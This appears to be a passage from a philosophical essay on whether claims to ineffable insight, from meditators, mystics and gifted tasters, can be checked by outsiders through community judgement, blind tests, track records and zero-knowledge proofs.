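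The first is good observation. Because the observer here is also the person having the experience, Tart gives up the ideal of a detached observer and asks investigators to study each observer's habits and correct for them.

Tart's view depends mainly on the rule that observations must be public, meaning that any properly trained observer can repeat them. If others set up the conditions an investigator described and have a different experience, the description was wrong or left out something essential. This rule is admirably strict, because a failure counts against the investigator rather than the newcomer. But Tart also says that nobody yet knows what adequate training would be, and that some people may lack the inborn capacity for it. An investigator whose results nobody can repeat could therefore always reply that the wrong people had tried.

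Tart defends the restriction to trained observers by pointing to physics, where training takes years and a layman cannot confirm for himself what he is told. In *State-Specific Sciences*, a later version of the proposal, he admits that he once took an article about quarks for a joke. But someone who makes that mistake can still see that radios work and that eclipses arrive when astronomers say they will. Physicists' agreement impresses outsiders largely because it has results they can check. The comparison with physics would help meditators more if their training had such results too.

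Tart's most doubtful claim concerns his third rule, that theories must be logical. He thinks a different state of consciousness may bring a different logic. On his view, someone in the ordinary state can say whether they understand a theory from another state, but only a person who can enter both states can judge whether it is valid. Suppose that trained meditators report both that there are no selves and that each of them has an eternal soul. An outsider would call this a contradiction and ask them to look again. If they can answer that it is no contradiction in their state, they lose one of the best ways of finding out that they have made a mistake.

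Finally, a theory must have observable consequences, though Tart allows these to be experiences. Meditators might predict that anyone who loses the sense of having a body will next lose the sense of time. This prediction could fail, so it is a real test, but only of the order of the experiences, not of whether what they seem to reveal is true. Sleep researchers can likewise predict when people will dream without believing anything that happens in the dreams.

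Tart does not expect one state to overrule another, and where two of these sciences cover the same ground, he prefers to say that they complement each other. His own example makes this hard to accept. A man on LSD tells the investigator that the two of them are one and that there are no separate selves, and the investigator writes down "confused sense of identity". If the two remarks merely complement each other, the investigator doesn't have to give up any belief because of what the man said. But if the man meant that the investigator was wrong about how many selves were in the room, they can't both be right.

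Tart states several of the other objections himself. In many altered states, the truth seems so obvious that people lose the wish to check it. Imagination can become so vivid that whatever a person imagines seems real. One person's illusion can also pass to another in the same state, producing "false consensual validation". Tart proposes testing predictions against further experience. This may not be enough, because an illusion that can spread between people might also affect the experiences used to test it.

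Tart also thinks that if someone can grasp an experience but not convey it, there could be a science of it with only one member, though it would be much weaker than ordinary science. Wittgenstein's diarist is such a scientist, and Wittgenstein would have said that she has no science at all. Tart makes a better suggestion in a note to the later version, which points out that people teach swimming although nobody has described it well in words. The meditator's teacher may likewise be able to bring him to an insight she cannot state. This would explain how the insight spreads, though people can also teach mistakes without stating them.

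*The consciousness disciplines and the behavioral sciences* (Walsh, 1980) made a similar proposal in a psychiatric journal, comparing Eastern contemplative disciplines with Western science. Markham Kirsten, a Californian doctor, objected in a published letter to the editor that he saw little difference between these disciplines and the spiritual experience of a born-again Christian. He argued that if psychoanalysis and the disciplines were both correct, each should be able to help explain the other, and that if the disciplines were immune to investigation, they belonged in journals of philosophy and religion. Walsh replied that science is defined by its method, not its subject matter, and that researchers were already measuring the physiological and chemical effects of meditation. Such measurements show that the disciplines can be investigated, but they do not show whether a meditator is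 right about the self.

No science of the kind Tart proposed existed when he wrote in 1972, and much later, in *Psychoactive Sacramentals*, he still called the idea "too far ahead of its time in most fields". Researchers have made some progress on the preliminary task of sorting the states. Cardeña (2025), in *A Consensus Taxonomy of Altered Nonordinary States of Consciousness*, reports that an international group agreed on eight kinds, including "unity/mystical". The group used a modified Delphi method. In the usual version, experts answer questions, learn how their colleagues answered, and then answer again. This is a sensible way to settle a vocabulary, but the experts' final agreement is poor evidence that they were right, because the procedure is meant to bring their answers together.

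### Watching the teacher

Religious traditions have been judging claims to insight for much longer, and some of their methods need no altered state. The Majjhima Nikāya's *Vīmaṁsaka Suttaṁ* (1995), an early Buddhist discourse cited here in a modern translation, is about a monk who cannot read minds and wants to know whether the Buddha is fully enlightened. The Buddha tells the monk to investigate him by what can be seen and heard, in roughly this order:

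1. The monk looks for anything impure in the teacher's conduct and speech, then for a mixture of pure and impure, and then for what is pure.
2. He asks whether the teacher has been like this for a long time or only recently.
3. He asks whether the teacher has become famous, and if so, whether the usual dangers of fame have appeared. They cannot show themselves in somebody unknown.
4. He asks whether the teacher's restraint comes from fear or from having lost the desire.
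5. He puts the questions about purity to the teacher directly.
6. He listens to the teaching, comes to know some part of it for himself, and on that basis places confidence in the teacher.

This order is shrewd because a fraud can behave well for an afternoon more easily than over years and among admirers. If others ask the monk for evidence about the teacher's motives, he must be able to give it. He can say that the teacher despises nobody, whether they behave well or badly, and that he himself has heard the teacher's own account.

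Anālayo (2010), in *The Scope of Free Inquiry*, translates a parallel version that survives in Chinese. It calls the Buddha "this venerable one" throughout, as one would any other monk, wording he thinks is probably older. Its test is also whether the teacher has practised consistently, not how long ago he attained anything. Anālayo thinks the date of an attainment proves little. In another discourse, King Pasenadi doubts the Buddha's awakening because he is so young, and the Buddha answers that people should not underestimate even a young monk.

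The meditator's sister can carry out the first five steps herself. They can give her good reason to reject a teacher, since cruelty or greed would count heavily against someone who claims to have lost all such desires. They give her less reason to accept one, because a person can be kind, modest and celibate for forty years and still be mistaken about the self. Only the last step bears on the teaching itself, and it requires the disciple to see something personally. Anālayo explains that a disciple who has reached the first stage of awakening would be certain that the person who taught it must be awakened too. That inference is reasonable but could be wrong, just as a good swimming coach need not be an Olympic swimmer. According to the discourse, nobody, human or divine, can shake this final confidence. Tart, by contrast, wanted his investigators to keep questioning whatever seemed obvious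 to them.

### The interview room

In Zen, the teacher examines the student. In the Rinzai school of Japanese Zen, a student works on a kōan, a question or brief exchange such as "What is the sound of one hand?" The student goes alone to the master's room, repeats the kōan and presents a response, which may be a phrase, a gesture or a shout. The master may ask further questions to see whether the response was borrowed, and then ends the interview by ringing a handbell. The master rejects most responses, and students sometimes fail for months. Those who get through a long series of kōans may, after many years, receive *inka*, the master's certificate that they can teach and certify others.

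The method suits an insight that nobody can state, because the master asks for a performance rather than a description. Students also fail constantly, as they should in a genuine examination. But the interview is secret and usually has one judge, who holds the post because an earlier judge passed him. If a lineage went wrong at some point, every later master would have passed the same faulty examination. In 1916 an anonymous Japanese critic published a collection of kōans with the answers masters accepted. A master's follow-up questions may well catch a student who has memorized them, but nobody outside the room can find out how often.

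### Teresa's tests

Teresa of Avila worried less about fraud than about being deceived herself. In *Interior Castle*, she names three possible sources of words heard in prayer: God, the devil and the person's own imagination. Words from the imagination, she writes, bring no certainty, peace or inner consolation. Her tests were scripture, church superiors and conduct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a fourth, how vivid the memory of the experience remains.

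Teresa of Ávila needed ways to test her visions. Phillips (1995) recounts in *Mysticism and Epistemology* that while praying on the feast of St Peter, she became conscious of Christ beside her, though she saw nothing with "the eyes of the body" or those of the soul. Some of the people she told wanted to exorcise her, and some of her confessors were afraid to hear her confession. She accepted that others should examine her experience and regretted only that they doubted it. She also thought the devil could make her mistake a true vision for a false one, so rejecting every vision would not have made her safe.

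She treated scripture as the final test of her experiences. If one departed from it in the slightest, she would be more convinced that it came from the devil than she had ever been that it came from God. The community that taught her what to expect therefore also controlled the only test that could overrule her. The philosopher Nelson Pike objected that this reasoning is circular. Agreement with scripture is a reason to trust a vision only if scripture is true, and the vision's effects on character are a reason only for someone who already accepts the Christian worldview.

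Phillips answers that Pike has misunderstood what the tests are for. Teresa's tests show what it means, within a Christian life, to say that something comes from God. She was not using them to prove from outside that Christianity is true. On this account, the link between a true vision and a better character is a matter of meaning. It would make no sense to say that Christ had visited someone and that the visit had made them mean and deceitful, because people would then deny that it had been Christ.

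This clears Teresa of arguing in a circle, but it makes the test much less useful to an outsider. If nothing that makes a person worse could count as a visit from Christ, then the improvement of everyone whom Christ visits is no evidence that he visits anyone. Teresa could still be wrong about a particular vision, if she judged it to be from God and found a month later that it had left her dry and restless. She says that she has heard words from the devil two or three times, so she did sometimes decide that an experience of hers was not from God.

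William James wanted a test that did not depend on scripture. On his test by fruits, an experience is genuine if it leads to a better life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different traditions may disagree about which fruits are good. Even with a fruit that nearly everyone values, such as patience with a difficult relative, if the meditator and the yogi both become more patient, the test cannot help decide whether the self is an illusion or an eternal soul.

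### Whether only the omniscient can recognise omniscience

The Indian philosopher Kumārila, who defended the authority of the Vedas, raised the general difficulty in the seventh century when he attacked the Buddhist claim that the Buddha was omniscient. He asked how the Buddha's contemporaries could have known it. He argued that only another omniscient person could confirm that someone knows everything, and a third would then have to confirm the second's omniscience, so there would have to be many omniscient people. And if nobody could recognise the Buddha's omniscience, it gave nobody a reason to accept his words.

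The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti replied that people need a teacher who knows what to seek, what to avoid and, above all, how suffering ends, not one who knows how many insects there are. If seeing very far made someone an authority, he joked, we should worship vultures. He held that hearers can test a teaching by perception and inference where these apply, and may then have some reason to trust the teacher on matters they cannot test this way. In the next century Śāntarakṣita added that one person's inability to perceive another's omniscience does not show that it is absent, and that people can infer a teacher's knowledge from his true and unmatched teaching.

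Kumārila is right about omniscience, since a finite number of correct answers never shows that someone knows everything. But he would be wrong about knowledge in general, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who could not discover which two primes multiply to give 8,633 can easily confirm that 89 and 97 do. So the sister can test an enlightened person without being enlightened herself, provided that the insight yields a result she can check. Dharmakīrti offers the end of suffering, which is a good candidate because the student can notice it. But ending suffering doesn't show that the teacher is right about things nobody can check, such as past lives, just as curing headaches doesn't show that a doctor is right about the origin of the universe.

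### When the judges disagree

If trained people can recognise insight, they should mostly agree about who has it. Robert Sharf, an American scholar of Buddhism, reports in his 1995 article *Buddhist Modernism and the Rhetoric of Meditative Experience* that they do not. Teachers of insight meditation used the same traditional names for the stages of the path but disagreed about which experiences counted as which stage. Some certified experiences as the first stage of awakening that others considered only a deep state of concentration. In Japan, one modern Zen lineage recognised a first awakening in many lay students after short retreats, but teachers in the older schools doubted that these were awakenings. Bocking, who says that Sharf's argument draws on fieldwork in modern Asian Buddhism, calls it powerful and unsettling.

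Disagreement among teachers about a student's awakening does not by itself show that they see nothing, since radiologists also disagree about X-rays. But surgery can eventually settle a disagreement between radiologists. Teachers have no comparable test, and each may be concerned about their reputation or a rival lineage. Sharf's evidence is limited because he reports teachers' disputes and did not have several teachers judge the same students separately. The disputes still show that these communities have no agreed way to settle hard cases.

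Sharf also doubts that the traditions relied on such judgements as much as modern readers suppose. In *The Rhetoric of Experience and the Study of Religion*, Sharf (2000) observes that the classic Buddhist meditation manuals look like expert reports, but their writers rarely claim to describe their own experience. Their authority came from mastery of scripture. He traces the idea that experience is the heart of Hinduism to the twentieth-century philosopher Sarvepalli Radhakrishnan, whose interest in experience came partly from reading James. If so, Radhakrishnan and James are not independent witnesses when they agree. In a doctoral thesis, *Western Rationalism and the Visionary Nature of Meditative Experience in the Buddhist Tradition*, Chris Williams questions Sharf's view that meditation played an insignificant part in that tradition.

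Alston would allow a meditator to appeal to a long-established practice, so the age of the practice matters. In *Is mindfulness Buddhist?*, Sharf (2015) traces the popular practice of "bare attention", watching the flow of consciousness without judging it, to Burmese reformers of the early twentieth century, and argues that it fits poorly with older Theravāda teaching. If the meditator learned bare attention on his retreat, the community trained to check his claims may be about a hundred years old.

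### Whether training finds the experience or makes it

Even if the judges agreed, their training might have taught them all to notice something, or it might have produced the experience it taught them to expect. Scholars of mysticism have argued about this for decades.

Walter Stace held that mystics everywhere have the same basic experience and then describe it in the terms of their own religion. Later scholars called the purest form of this experience a "pure consciousness event", in which a person is awake but has no thoughts, sensations or sense of self. Steven Katz argued instead that beliefs and training shape every experience as it happens, so Christian and Buddhist mystics have different experiences, not just different ways of describing them. In the strongest version of his view, a mystic's tradition completely determines the experience, and the experience can add nothing to what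 the mystic has already learned.

The strong version does not easily explain experiences that depart from what a tradition taught. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who had mystical experiences without training or expecting them, and mystics who became heretics. Kabbalists, the mystics of Judaism, came to understand the word for "commandment" as "joining" with God. Meditation also seems to loosen people's habitual concepts, so it might let them experience something their culture had not prepared them for. In an old comparison, a doctor with a headache feels the same pain as anyone else and supplies the medical terms afterwards.

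Stace's view also has problems. It implies that many mystics misdescribed their experiences, and when a Christian reports distinct stages of union with God, it is hard to see why these must all be later interpretation. A mystic who has spent years hoping for an empty mind may also remember a fairly quiet one as empty. Brain scans show different patterns for different practices, which suggests different experiences but does not prove it. Scholars cannot settle the question by comparing the experiences directly, because they have only the reports that mystics give afterwards, and both sides agree that culture shapes those reports.

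Even a milder version of Katz's view is a problem for the sister. If training only influences what people experience, agreement among people with the same training is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the training would have produced some agreement even if there were nothing to find. Stace's view doesn't help the meditator much either, since, as James pointed out, the feeling that mystics share fits almost any philosophy.

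### What a checking community would have to do

The same risk exists with microscopes. In 1923 the American biologist Theophilus Painter concluded that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and for about thirty years trained people examined their own slides and agreed. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, using better preparations, counted 46. They mentioned colleagues who had repeatedly counted 46 but had broken off their study of human cells because they could not find all 48. Those colleagues were trained and careful, and their count was right, but they blamed their own material because they expected 48.

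The community corrected itself because its claims could be checked against the slides and somebody eventually published the discrepancy. A contemplative community can do the same only if a well-trained person can look and find nothing, and someone writes that down. Suppose that 100 people begin a training, 90 leave and the remaining 10 all report the same insight. If most of the 90 left because they saw nothing, agreement is about 10% among everyone who began, although it is unanimous among those who finished. A teacher may be right that those people did not practise properly, but if she can say how much practice is enough only after learning what a student found, no failure can count against the insight.

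The judges also have to reach their verdicts separately. Suppose two Zen masters each pass 80% of their advanced students. If they judged the same students at random, passing 80% each, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Agreement in 70 cases out of 100 would therefore show almost nothing. Agreement in 95 would show that they were responding to something in the students, but only if neither master knew the other's verdicts or which students were favourites. No lineage would have to put its insight into words for such a trial, because the masters would only have to see the same students and write down "yes" or "no".

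Finally, recruits should not know what they are supposed to find. This is the hardest condition for a religion to meet, because the teaching usually comes first and gives people their reason to train. Teresa knew her scripture before her visions, and the monk in the discourse hears the teaching before he verifies it. But a teacher could give some beginners the instructions for a practice without the doctrine, then ask them what they experienced. If beginners taught by a Buddhist and beginners taught by a yogi both reported the absence of a self, the reports from the yogi's students would be more informative, because classical yoga teaches that there is a self.

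Even a community that did all this could agree on something false. Anyone who presses gently on the side of one eye while looking at the moon will see two moons. People who have never heard of the effect report it, separate judges would agree on who had seen it, and those who do it wrongly see only one. Nobody concludes that there are two moons, because there are other ways to check. A meditator's teachers could show in the same way that their training reliably produces an experience in which the self seems to vanish. To learn whether there was a self to begin with, the sister would need a way to check that does not rely on that training.

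## What blind tests and track records can establish

The meditator's sister wants a check that does not rely on his training. Such a check exists for many abilities that nobody can describe. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume borrows an example from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen are asked to judge a large cask of supposedly excellent wine. One calls it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other calls it good apart from a taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

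The people who had laughed could see that they were wrong by looking in the cask, without needing better palates. Hume adds that if nobody had emptied it, the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate, but it would have been harder to convince every bystander. Unlike most tests, finding the key showed both that the kinsmen could taste something the others missed and that they were right about what it was.

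Hume thinks agreed principles of art can prove good critics right, as the key on a leather thong at the bottom of the cask did for Sancho's kinsmen, who had tasted iron and leather in the wine. If a bad critic accepts a principle in works he already admires, someone can show him that it also applies to the poem he failed to appreciate. This proof is weaker because the principles come from what people have long enjoyed, whereas the key was in the cask whether or not anyone could taste it.

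### Eight cups of tea

The statistician Ronald Fisher, in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956), describes a test for a lady who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The test is blind, meaning the experimenter removes every other cue, so she can succeed reliably only if she has the ability. Fisher makes eight cups, four with the milk first and four with the tea first, and tells her so. He then hands her the cups in random order and asks her to sort them into the two groups.

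To find how likely she is to succeed by luck, he counts the possible selections. She could choose four cups one after another in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways. But the same four cups can be chosen in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different orders, so there are only 1,680/24 = 70 different selections. Only one is right, so someone who tastes no difference has a 1 in 70 chance of a perfect score, or about 1.4%.

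She can get exactly three of the four milk-first cups right in 16 ways, because there are four ways to choose the three right cups and four ways to choose the wrong one. Anyone who would accept three right as proof would also accept four, so Fisher adds the one perfect selection. A guesser does at least this well in 17 of the 70 possible selections, or 24% of the time, so with eight cups a single mistake means she has not shown the ability.

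It is impossible to make eight cups alike in everything but the order of milk and tea. Some will be hotter, or have thicker rims. Fisher's worst case is an experimenter who puts sugar in all the milk-first cups and in none of the others. Anyone who can taste sugar can then separate the two groups and, by guessing which is which, pass half the time. Random assignment solves this problem. Suppose that four cups have thick rims and the lady, without realising it, always picks those four as the milk-first cups. If Fisher draws lots to decide which cups get the milk first, the chance that he draws those four is one in 70.

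Even so, Fisher did not think that one success demonstrates an ability, because a one-in-a-million chance will come up about once in a million times. If 70 people who taste no difference all take his test, the probability that at least one of them gets a perfect score is about 63%. If many of the test takers only think they can taste the difference, anyone who passes should take the test again. A guesser would pass twice in a row only once in 4,900 tries on average.

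### How many trials

By convention, experimenters ignore results that luck would produce more than 5% of the time. Six cups are barely enough, because there are 20 possible selections and a guesser will pick the right one exactly 5% of the time. With twelve cups, the lady can get one cup of each kind wrong and still pass. There are 924 possible selections, of which one is perfect and 36 have one cup of each kind wrong, and a guesser will pick one of these 37 about 4% of the time.

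She could also take the eight-cup test ten times. A guesser would get two or more perfect scores out of ten less than 1% of the time, so the lady could fail eight times and still demonstrate her ability. Fisher insists that the calculation is worthless if anyone leaves out the failures.

It is also possible to fail someone who does have the ability. Suppose that the taster says she can tell two wines apart about three times in four. The experimenter tosses a coin before each glass to decide which wine to pour, and she names it. Her chance of passing depends heavily on the number of glasses:

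| Glasses | Right answers needed | Chance that a guesser passes | Chance that she passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 37% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 62% |
| 30 | 20 | 4.9% | 89% |

With only eight glasses, she will probably fail the test even though her claim is true. The two sides therefore need to agree first on how accurate she claims to be, and then choose enough glasses that someone that accurate would pass nearly every time. Tasting thirty glasses in one sitting would dull anyone's palate, so she should spread them over several days.

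People often test a claim without first settling exactly what it means. Fanshawe, in *Discovering experimental design*, asked 61 groups of medical students to plan a test of the tea claim, which he attributes to a real person, Muriel Bristol. Some groups took her to mean that she could always tell, others that she would be right more often than not. Two groups wanted to make all eight cups the same way without telling her. That could expose someone who falsely claims to be infallible, but it would tell them little about someone who claims to be right three times in four. Fisher doesn't report how she did, though other writers say that she could tell the difference.

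### A smell nobody had noticed

Joy Milne, a retired nurse from Perth, Scotland, noticed that her husband had begun to smell musky. Many years later doctors diagnosed him with Parkinson's disease, and she connected the two. At a public talk on stem cells she asked the neuroscientist Tilo Kunath whether people with Parkinson's smell different. Kunath told the magazine The Pathologist that he hadn't taken the question seriously until a colleague persuaded him to find and test her.

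Her memory of the smell was poor evidence, because people easily recall early signs of an illness once they know the diagnosis. The test did not depend on her memory. According to Scientific American's *A Supersmeller Can Detect the Scent of Parkinson's*, Kunath's team gave her twelve T-shirts, six from people with Parkinson's and six from people without it. She identified all six patients and said that one of the other people had the disease too. Someone choosing seven shirts at random would include all six patients' shirts in 6 of the 792 possible selections, or 1 in 132. Less than a year later, doctors diagnosed the seventh person with Parkinson's.

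The Pathologist gives different numbers, with 14 people, eight of whom had Parkinson's, and an accuracy of 92%, which fits eleven right answers out of twelve. On either account she did much better than chance, but the test was small.

Walton-Doyle, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder*, tested her again, this time on skin swabs. Milne is one of the paper's authors, but she did not know how many samples of each kind she had. Three came from people with Parkinson's, three from healthy people, and nine from people with a sleep disorder that often precedes Parkinson's, in which sleepers act out their dreams. She correctly told all the Parkinson's swabs from the healthy ones, which someone tossing a coin for each swab would have a 1 in 64 chance of doing. She also thought that three of the nine people with the sleep disorder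 smelled of Parkinson's, and two of those three later showed early signs of it. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because no one else in the group of nine developed such signs, and picking three of the nine at random would include both people 1 time in 12.

Chemists have partly worked out what Milne smells. In *Discovery of volatile biomarkers of Parkinson’s disease from sebum*, Trivedi, Sinclair and colleagues studied sebum, the oily substance that skin produces, from 43 patients and 21 other people. They separated its vapours into individual compounds and found 17 that helped to distinguish one group of patients from healthy people. Nine of the 17 also appeared in a second group, and four of those changed in the same direction in both groups. Milne sniffed the vapours as they left the machine and reported a very strong musky smell during the same two minutes that three of these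 four came out. The researchers then bought the compounds, put mixtures of them on swabs and asked her to rank the swabs by how much they smelled like Parkinson's, without telling her which was which. She consistently ranked the mixture of all nine compounds highest.

Trivedi and colleagues conclude only that these chemicals contribute to the smell. A researcher quoted in American Scientist's *On the Scent Trail of Parkinson's Disease* calls the study preliminary. In the 2025 study, a statistical model based on the vapours still misclassified about a fifth of the patients and healthy people.

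The chemistry gives outsiders some idea of what Milne was detecting, as the key did in the case of Sancho's kinsmen. The T-shirt test had already shown that she was detecting something, and it would have shown this even if no chemist had ever found a relevant molecule.

### A colour difference nobody else sees

Doctors could check Milne's answers by diagnosing the people who had worn the shirts. It seems harder to check a woman's claim that she sees differences between colours that look identical to everyone else.

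Such women might exist. Most people have three kinds of cone, the cells in the eye that respond to colour. About 12% of women carry a gene for a mild form of colour blindness and should have a fourth kind, because some of their cones use the normal gene and others use the altered one. In *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy* (2010), Jordan, Deeb and colleagues tested whether these women could use the fourth kind.

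Jordan and colleagues showed each woman three lights in quick succession, two of them pure orange and one a mixture of red and green, and she pressed a button to pick the odd one out. They didn't simply ask whether two lights looked alike, because one person may call a slight difference a match and another may not. For people with ordinary vision, some mixture of red and green looks the same as the orange, and they have to guess. The researchers didn't know in advance which mixture that would be for each person, so they tried 90 combinations of colour and brightness, three times each. They hid the edges of the lights, where stray colours might have given a clue, and played white noise through headphones so that nobody could hear the shutters.

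All 22 people in the comparison group had trouble with some of the mixtures, as did 17 of the 18 women who carried the more common form of the gene and all seven who carried the other form. The exception, whom the paper calls cDa29, made no mistakes, either then or when she was tested again two months later. If only five of the 90 combinations had looked the same to her, she would have had to guess right 15 times in a row with a one-in-three chance each time, which has a probability of about one in 14 million.

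Genetic analysis fitted cDa29's test result, since she had three well-separated pigments where most people have two. But another woman, whose pigments were almost as far apart, had an ordinary result, so nobody could have worked out from cDa29's genes alone what she can see.

The researchers did not need to see the difference themselves, because they had set the instrument and so knew which light was the mixture. A colour-blind experimenter could have run the whole study. This is how people usually test for an ability they lack.

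Even so, the test doesn't show them what her colours look like. In their later review, *Tetrachromacy*, Jordan and Mollon doubt that such a woman could use painting to convey "the added richness of her private gamut" to people who see fewer colours. They also criticise a study that asked people to mark the bands they saw in a spectrum. Women with two slightly different versions of one pigment marked ten bands on average, and other women marked 7.6. But drawing lines on a spectrum can itself make people see more bands, and nothing about the light makes ten the right answer. In the test with three lights, each trial had a right answer that didn't depend on anyone's impression.

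### Hands behind a screen

Practitioners of therapeutic touch, a treatment that many nurses have learned, hold their hands a few centimetres above a patient and say they can feel and smooth out a "human energy field". In 1996 Emily Rosa, then nine, tested some practitioners for a school science fair. *A Close Look at Therapeutic Touch* (Rosa, Rosa and colleagues, 1998) reports the results in a leading medical journal.

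Twenty-one practitioners with 1 to 27 years of experience each put both hands through holes in a screen, palms up. Emily tossed a coin to choose a hand, held her own 8 to 10 centimetres above it, and asked which hand was nearer to hers. The practitioners answered correctly in 123 of 280 trials, or 44%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. This is strong evidence against even a faint ability under those conditions, because practitioners who could sense the correct hand just 55% of the time would do this badly less than once in 5,000 such series.

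One practitioner reached the pass mark of eight out of ten, which Emily and her colleagues had set in advance, but scored only six on the retest. The paper gives the probability of passing by luck as 45 in 1,024, which is the probability of exactly eight right answers. The probability of eight or more is 56 in 1,024. With fifteen people in the first series, there was a 57% chance that at least one would pass by guessing, so a retest was necessary.

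Some practitioners explained afterwards that Emily's hand had left a "memory" in the air, which made it harder to sense where her hand was on later attempts. If that were true, they should have done well on their first attempts, but they got seven right and eight wrong.

Cynthia Poznanski Hutchison, who coordinated research for an organisation that teaches a similar treatment, offered a defence without that weakness. Science-Based Medicine's *Quackery is quackery even if it seems harmless* quotes her reply that practitioners do not have to be able to sense the field. The treatment might still help patients for reasons its practitioners misunderstand, and Emily never tested it on patients. To that extent, the paper was too quick to conclude that further professional use was unjustified. But the reply does not defend what the practitioners said about themselves before the test, when all of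 them described the sensations by which they detected the field.

A practitioner could also object that sensing a child's motionless hand is unlike sweeping one's own hands over a patient. That is a reason to design a better test, but outsiders have no reason to believe in the ability until somebody passes one.

### Proving a secret without telling it

Cryptographers have developed a kind of test, called a zero-knowledge proof, in which a person proves that she knows a secret without revealing any of it. *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*, by Quisquater, Guillou and Berson, illustrates it with a story about Ali Baba's cave. The textbook *Applied Cryptography* retells the story with two characters, Peggy, who has the secret, and Victor, who wants proof.

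A cave splits into a left and a right passage. A locked door joins their far ends, and it opens only for someone who says the magic words. Peggy says she knows the words, and she and Victor do the following:

1. Victor waits outside while Peggy walks down whichever passage she likes.
2. He comes in as far as the fork, where he cannot see her, and calls out "left" or "right" at random.
3. Peggy comes out of the passage he named. If she is in the other one, she uses the magic words to get through the door.
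4. They start again from the beginning.

If Peggy doesn't know the words, she can come out only the way she went in, so she will satisfy Victor half the time. Each round halves a cheat's chance of getting through, which falls to one in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after 20.

Victor learns nothing about the words. Suppose he films all 20 rounds. A woman who didn't know the words could make an equally good film by recording many rounds and cutting the ones in which she came out on the wrong side. Peggy's film therefore cannot contain any information about the words.

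For the same reason, the film won't convince anybody else. Peggy and Victor could have agreed beforehand what he would call out. Someone who doesn't trust Victor has to go to the cave and do the calling herself. William James held that a mystical insight has authority only for the person who has it. Peggy's knowledge also has no authority for outsiders until they test it, but any of them can test it.

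The meditator would tell his sister what he knows if he could, whereas Peggy could tell Victor the words and chooses not to. This difference doesn't affect whether a test would work, but the meditator would need something like the door, which opens only if the secret is genuine. Victor also has to know that the door is the only connection between the passages. If there is a tunnel, Peggy can come out on the correct side every time without knowing the words.

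### Teaching by example

Victor learns nothing about the words from the proof, but an insight that nobody can state may still be teachable. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut et al., 2025) reports an attempt to teach such insights in chess. AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. It cannot state any maxims, unlike the strong player in Ryle's example, who told her friend every rule she knew but could not make him play well.

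In any position, AlphaZero's internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from the ones it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept without naming it. They discarded most of these, keeping a concept only if it was teachable and contained something missing from human games. To test whether a concept was teachable, they showed examples to another network that lacked it and checked whether that network then chose the right moves in new positions.

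Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the concepts. They then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, and all four improved. The study had only four players, and part of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. Still, the result suggests that people can learn from examples something that no one has put into words, and that others can measure whether they have learned it.

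Teachers of meditation say something similar about their own methods, but AlphaZero's concepts help it win games, and anyone who can recognise checkmate can see who won. If a program had taught the grandmasters to copy its mistakes, they would have scored better on its puzzles but lost more games.

### When nobody can set a test

Researchers can't set fire to thirty houses to test whether a fire chief senses when a floor is about to collapse. They can examine the track records of such experts instead, though these can mislead in ways that a blind test does not.

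A dishonest share adviser, for instance, can write to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share will rise next week and half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to those who received the right prediction, and splits them in the same way. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct predictions and thinks the adviser is a genius. The arithmetic is the same as in the cave, but this person doesn't know about the 1,023 people who received a wrong prediction. A track record is evidence only if somebody wrote the predictions down beforehand and counted them all.

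Where even that is missing, an outsider can ask whether the person was ever in a position to learn. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied experts who rely on it, expected to disagree about this but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they give two conditions for trusting a person's intuitions. The situation must be regular enough that the available cues reliably predict particular outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice with good feedback to learn which cues matter. The person's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether an intuition is correct.

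Kahneman and Klein give the example of nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. But sick babies differ from healthy ones in regular ways, and the nurses soon learned which babies had been ill. Kahneman and Klein think that people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts fail the first condition, regularity, however experienced they are.

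Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients on his ward would get typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between. His predictions came true because he was infecting the patients, so his track record was not evidence of good judgment.

The taster satisfies both conditions if she regularly sees the labels afterwards. The philosopher satisfies neither very well, since nothing has ever settled whether van Inwagen or Lewis was right about free will. The meditator has practised for a long time, but if he was wrong about the self, nothing on his retreats would have shown it. He could therefore be just as confident if he were wrong, though failing the conditions doesn't show that he is wrong.

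Someone can also satisfy the conditions in one subject but not in another. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas, mostly without proofs. Mathematicians later checked them and found that nearly all were correct. But he was equally sure of some results about prime numbers that turned out to be false.

### From an ability to the truth

People can have an ability and be mistaken about how it works. Ramanujan credited his family's goddess, Namagiri, with his formulas. The formulas were right, but they would have been right whatever their source. Their success is evidence for the goddess only if she would make it more likely than a great mathematical mind would.

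A blind test can confirm that people have an ability even when they are wrong about how it works. Psychologists have found a non-religious example of this. Some blind people can tell that there is a wall in front of them, and many used to say that they felt it as a slight pressure on the face. In *Facial Vision*, Supa, Cotzin and Dallenbach (1944) had blind people and blindfolded sighted people walk towards a screen. They could still detect it when their faces and hands were covered with thick cloth, but they walked into it when their ears were plugged. They had been hearing echoes, although to some of them it felt like touch.

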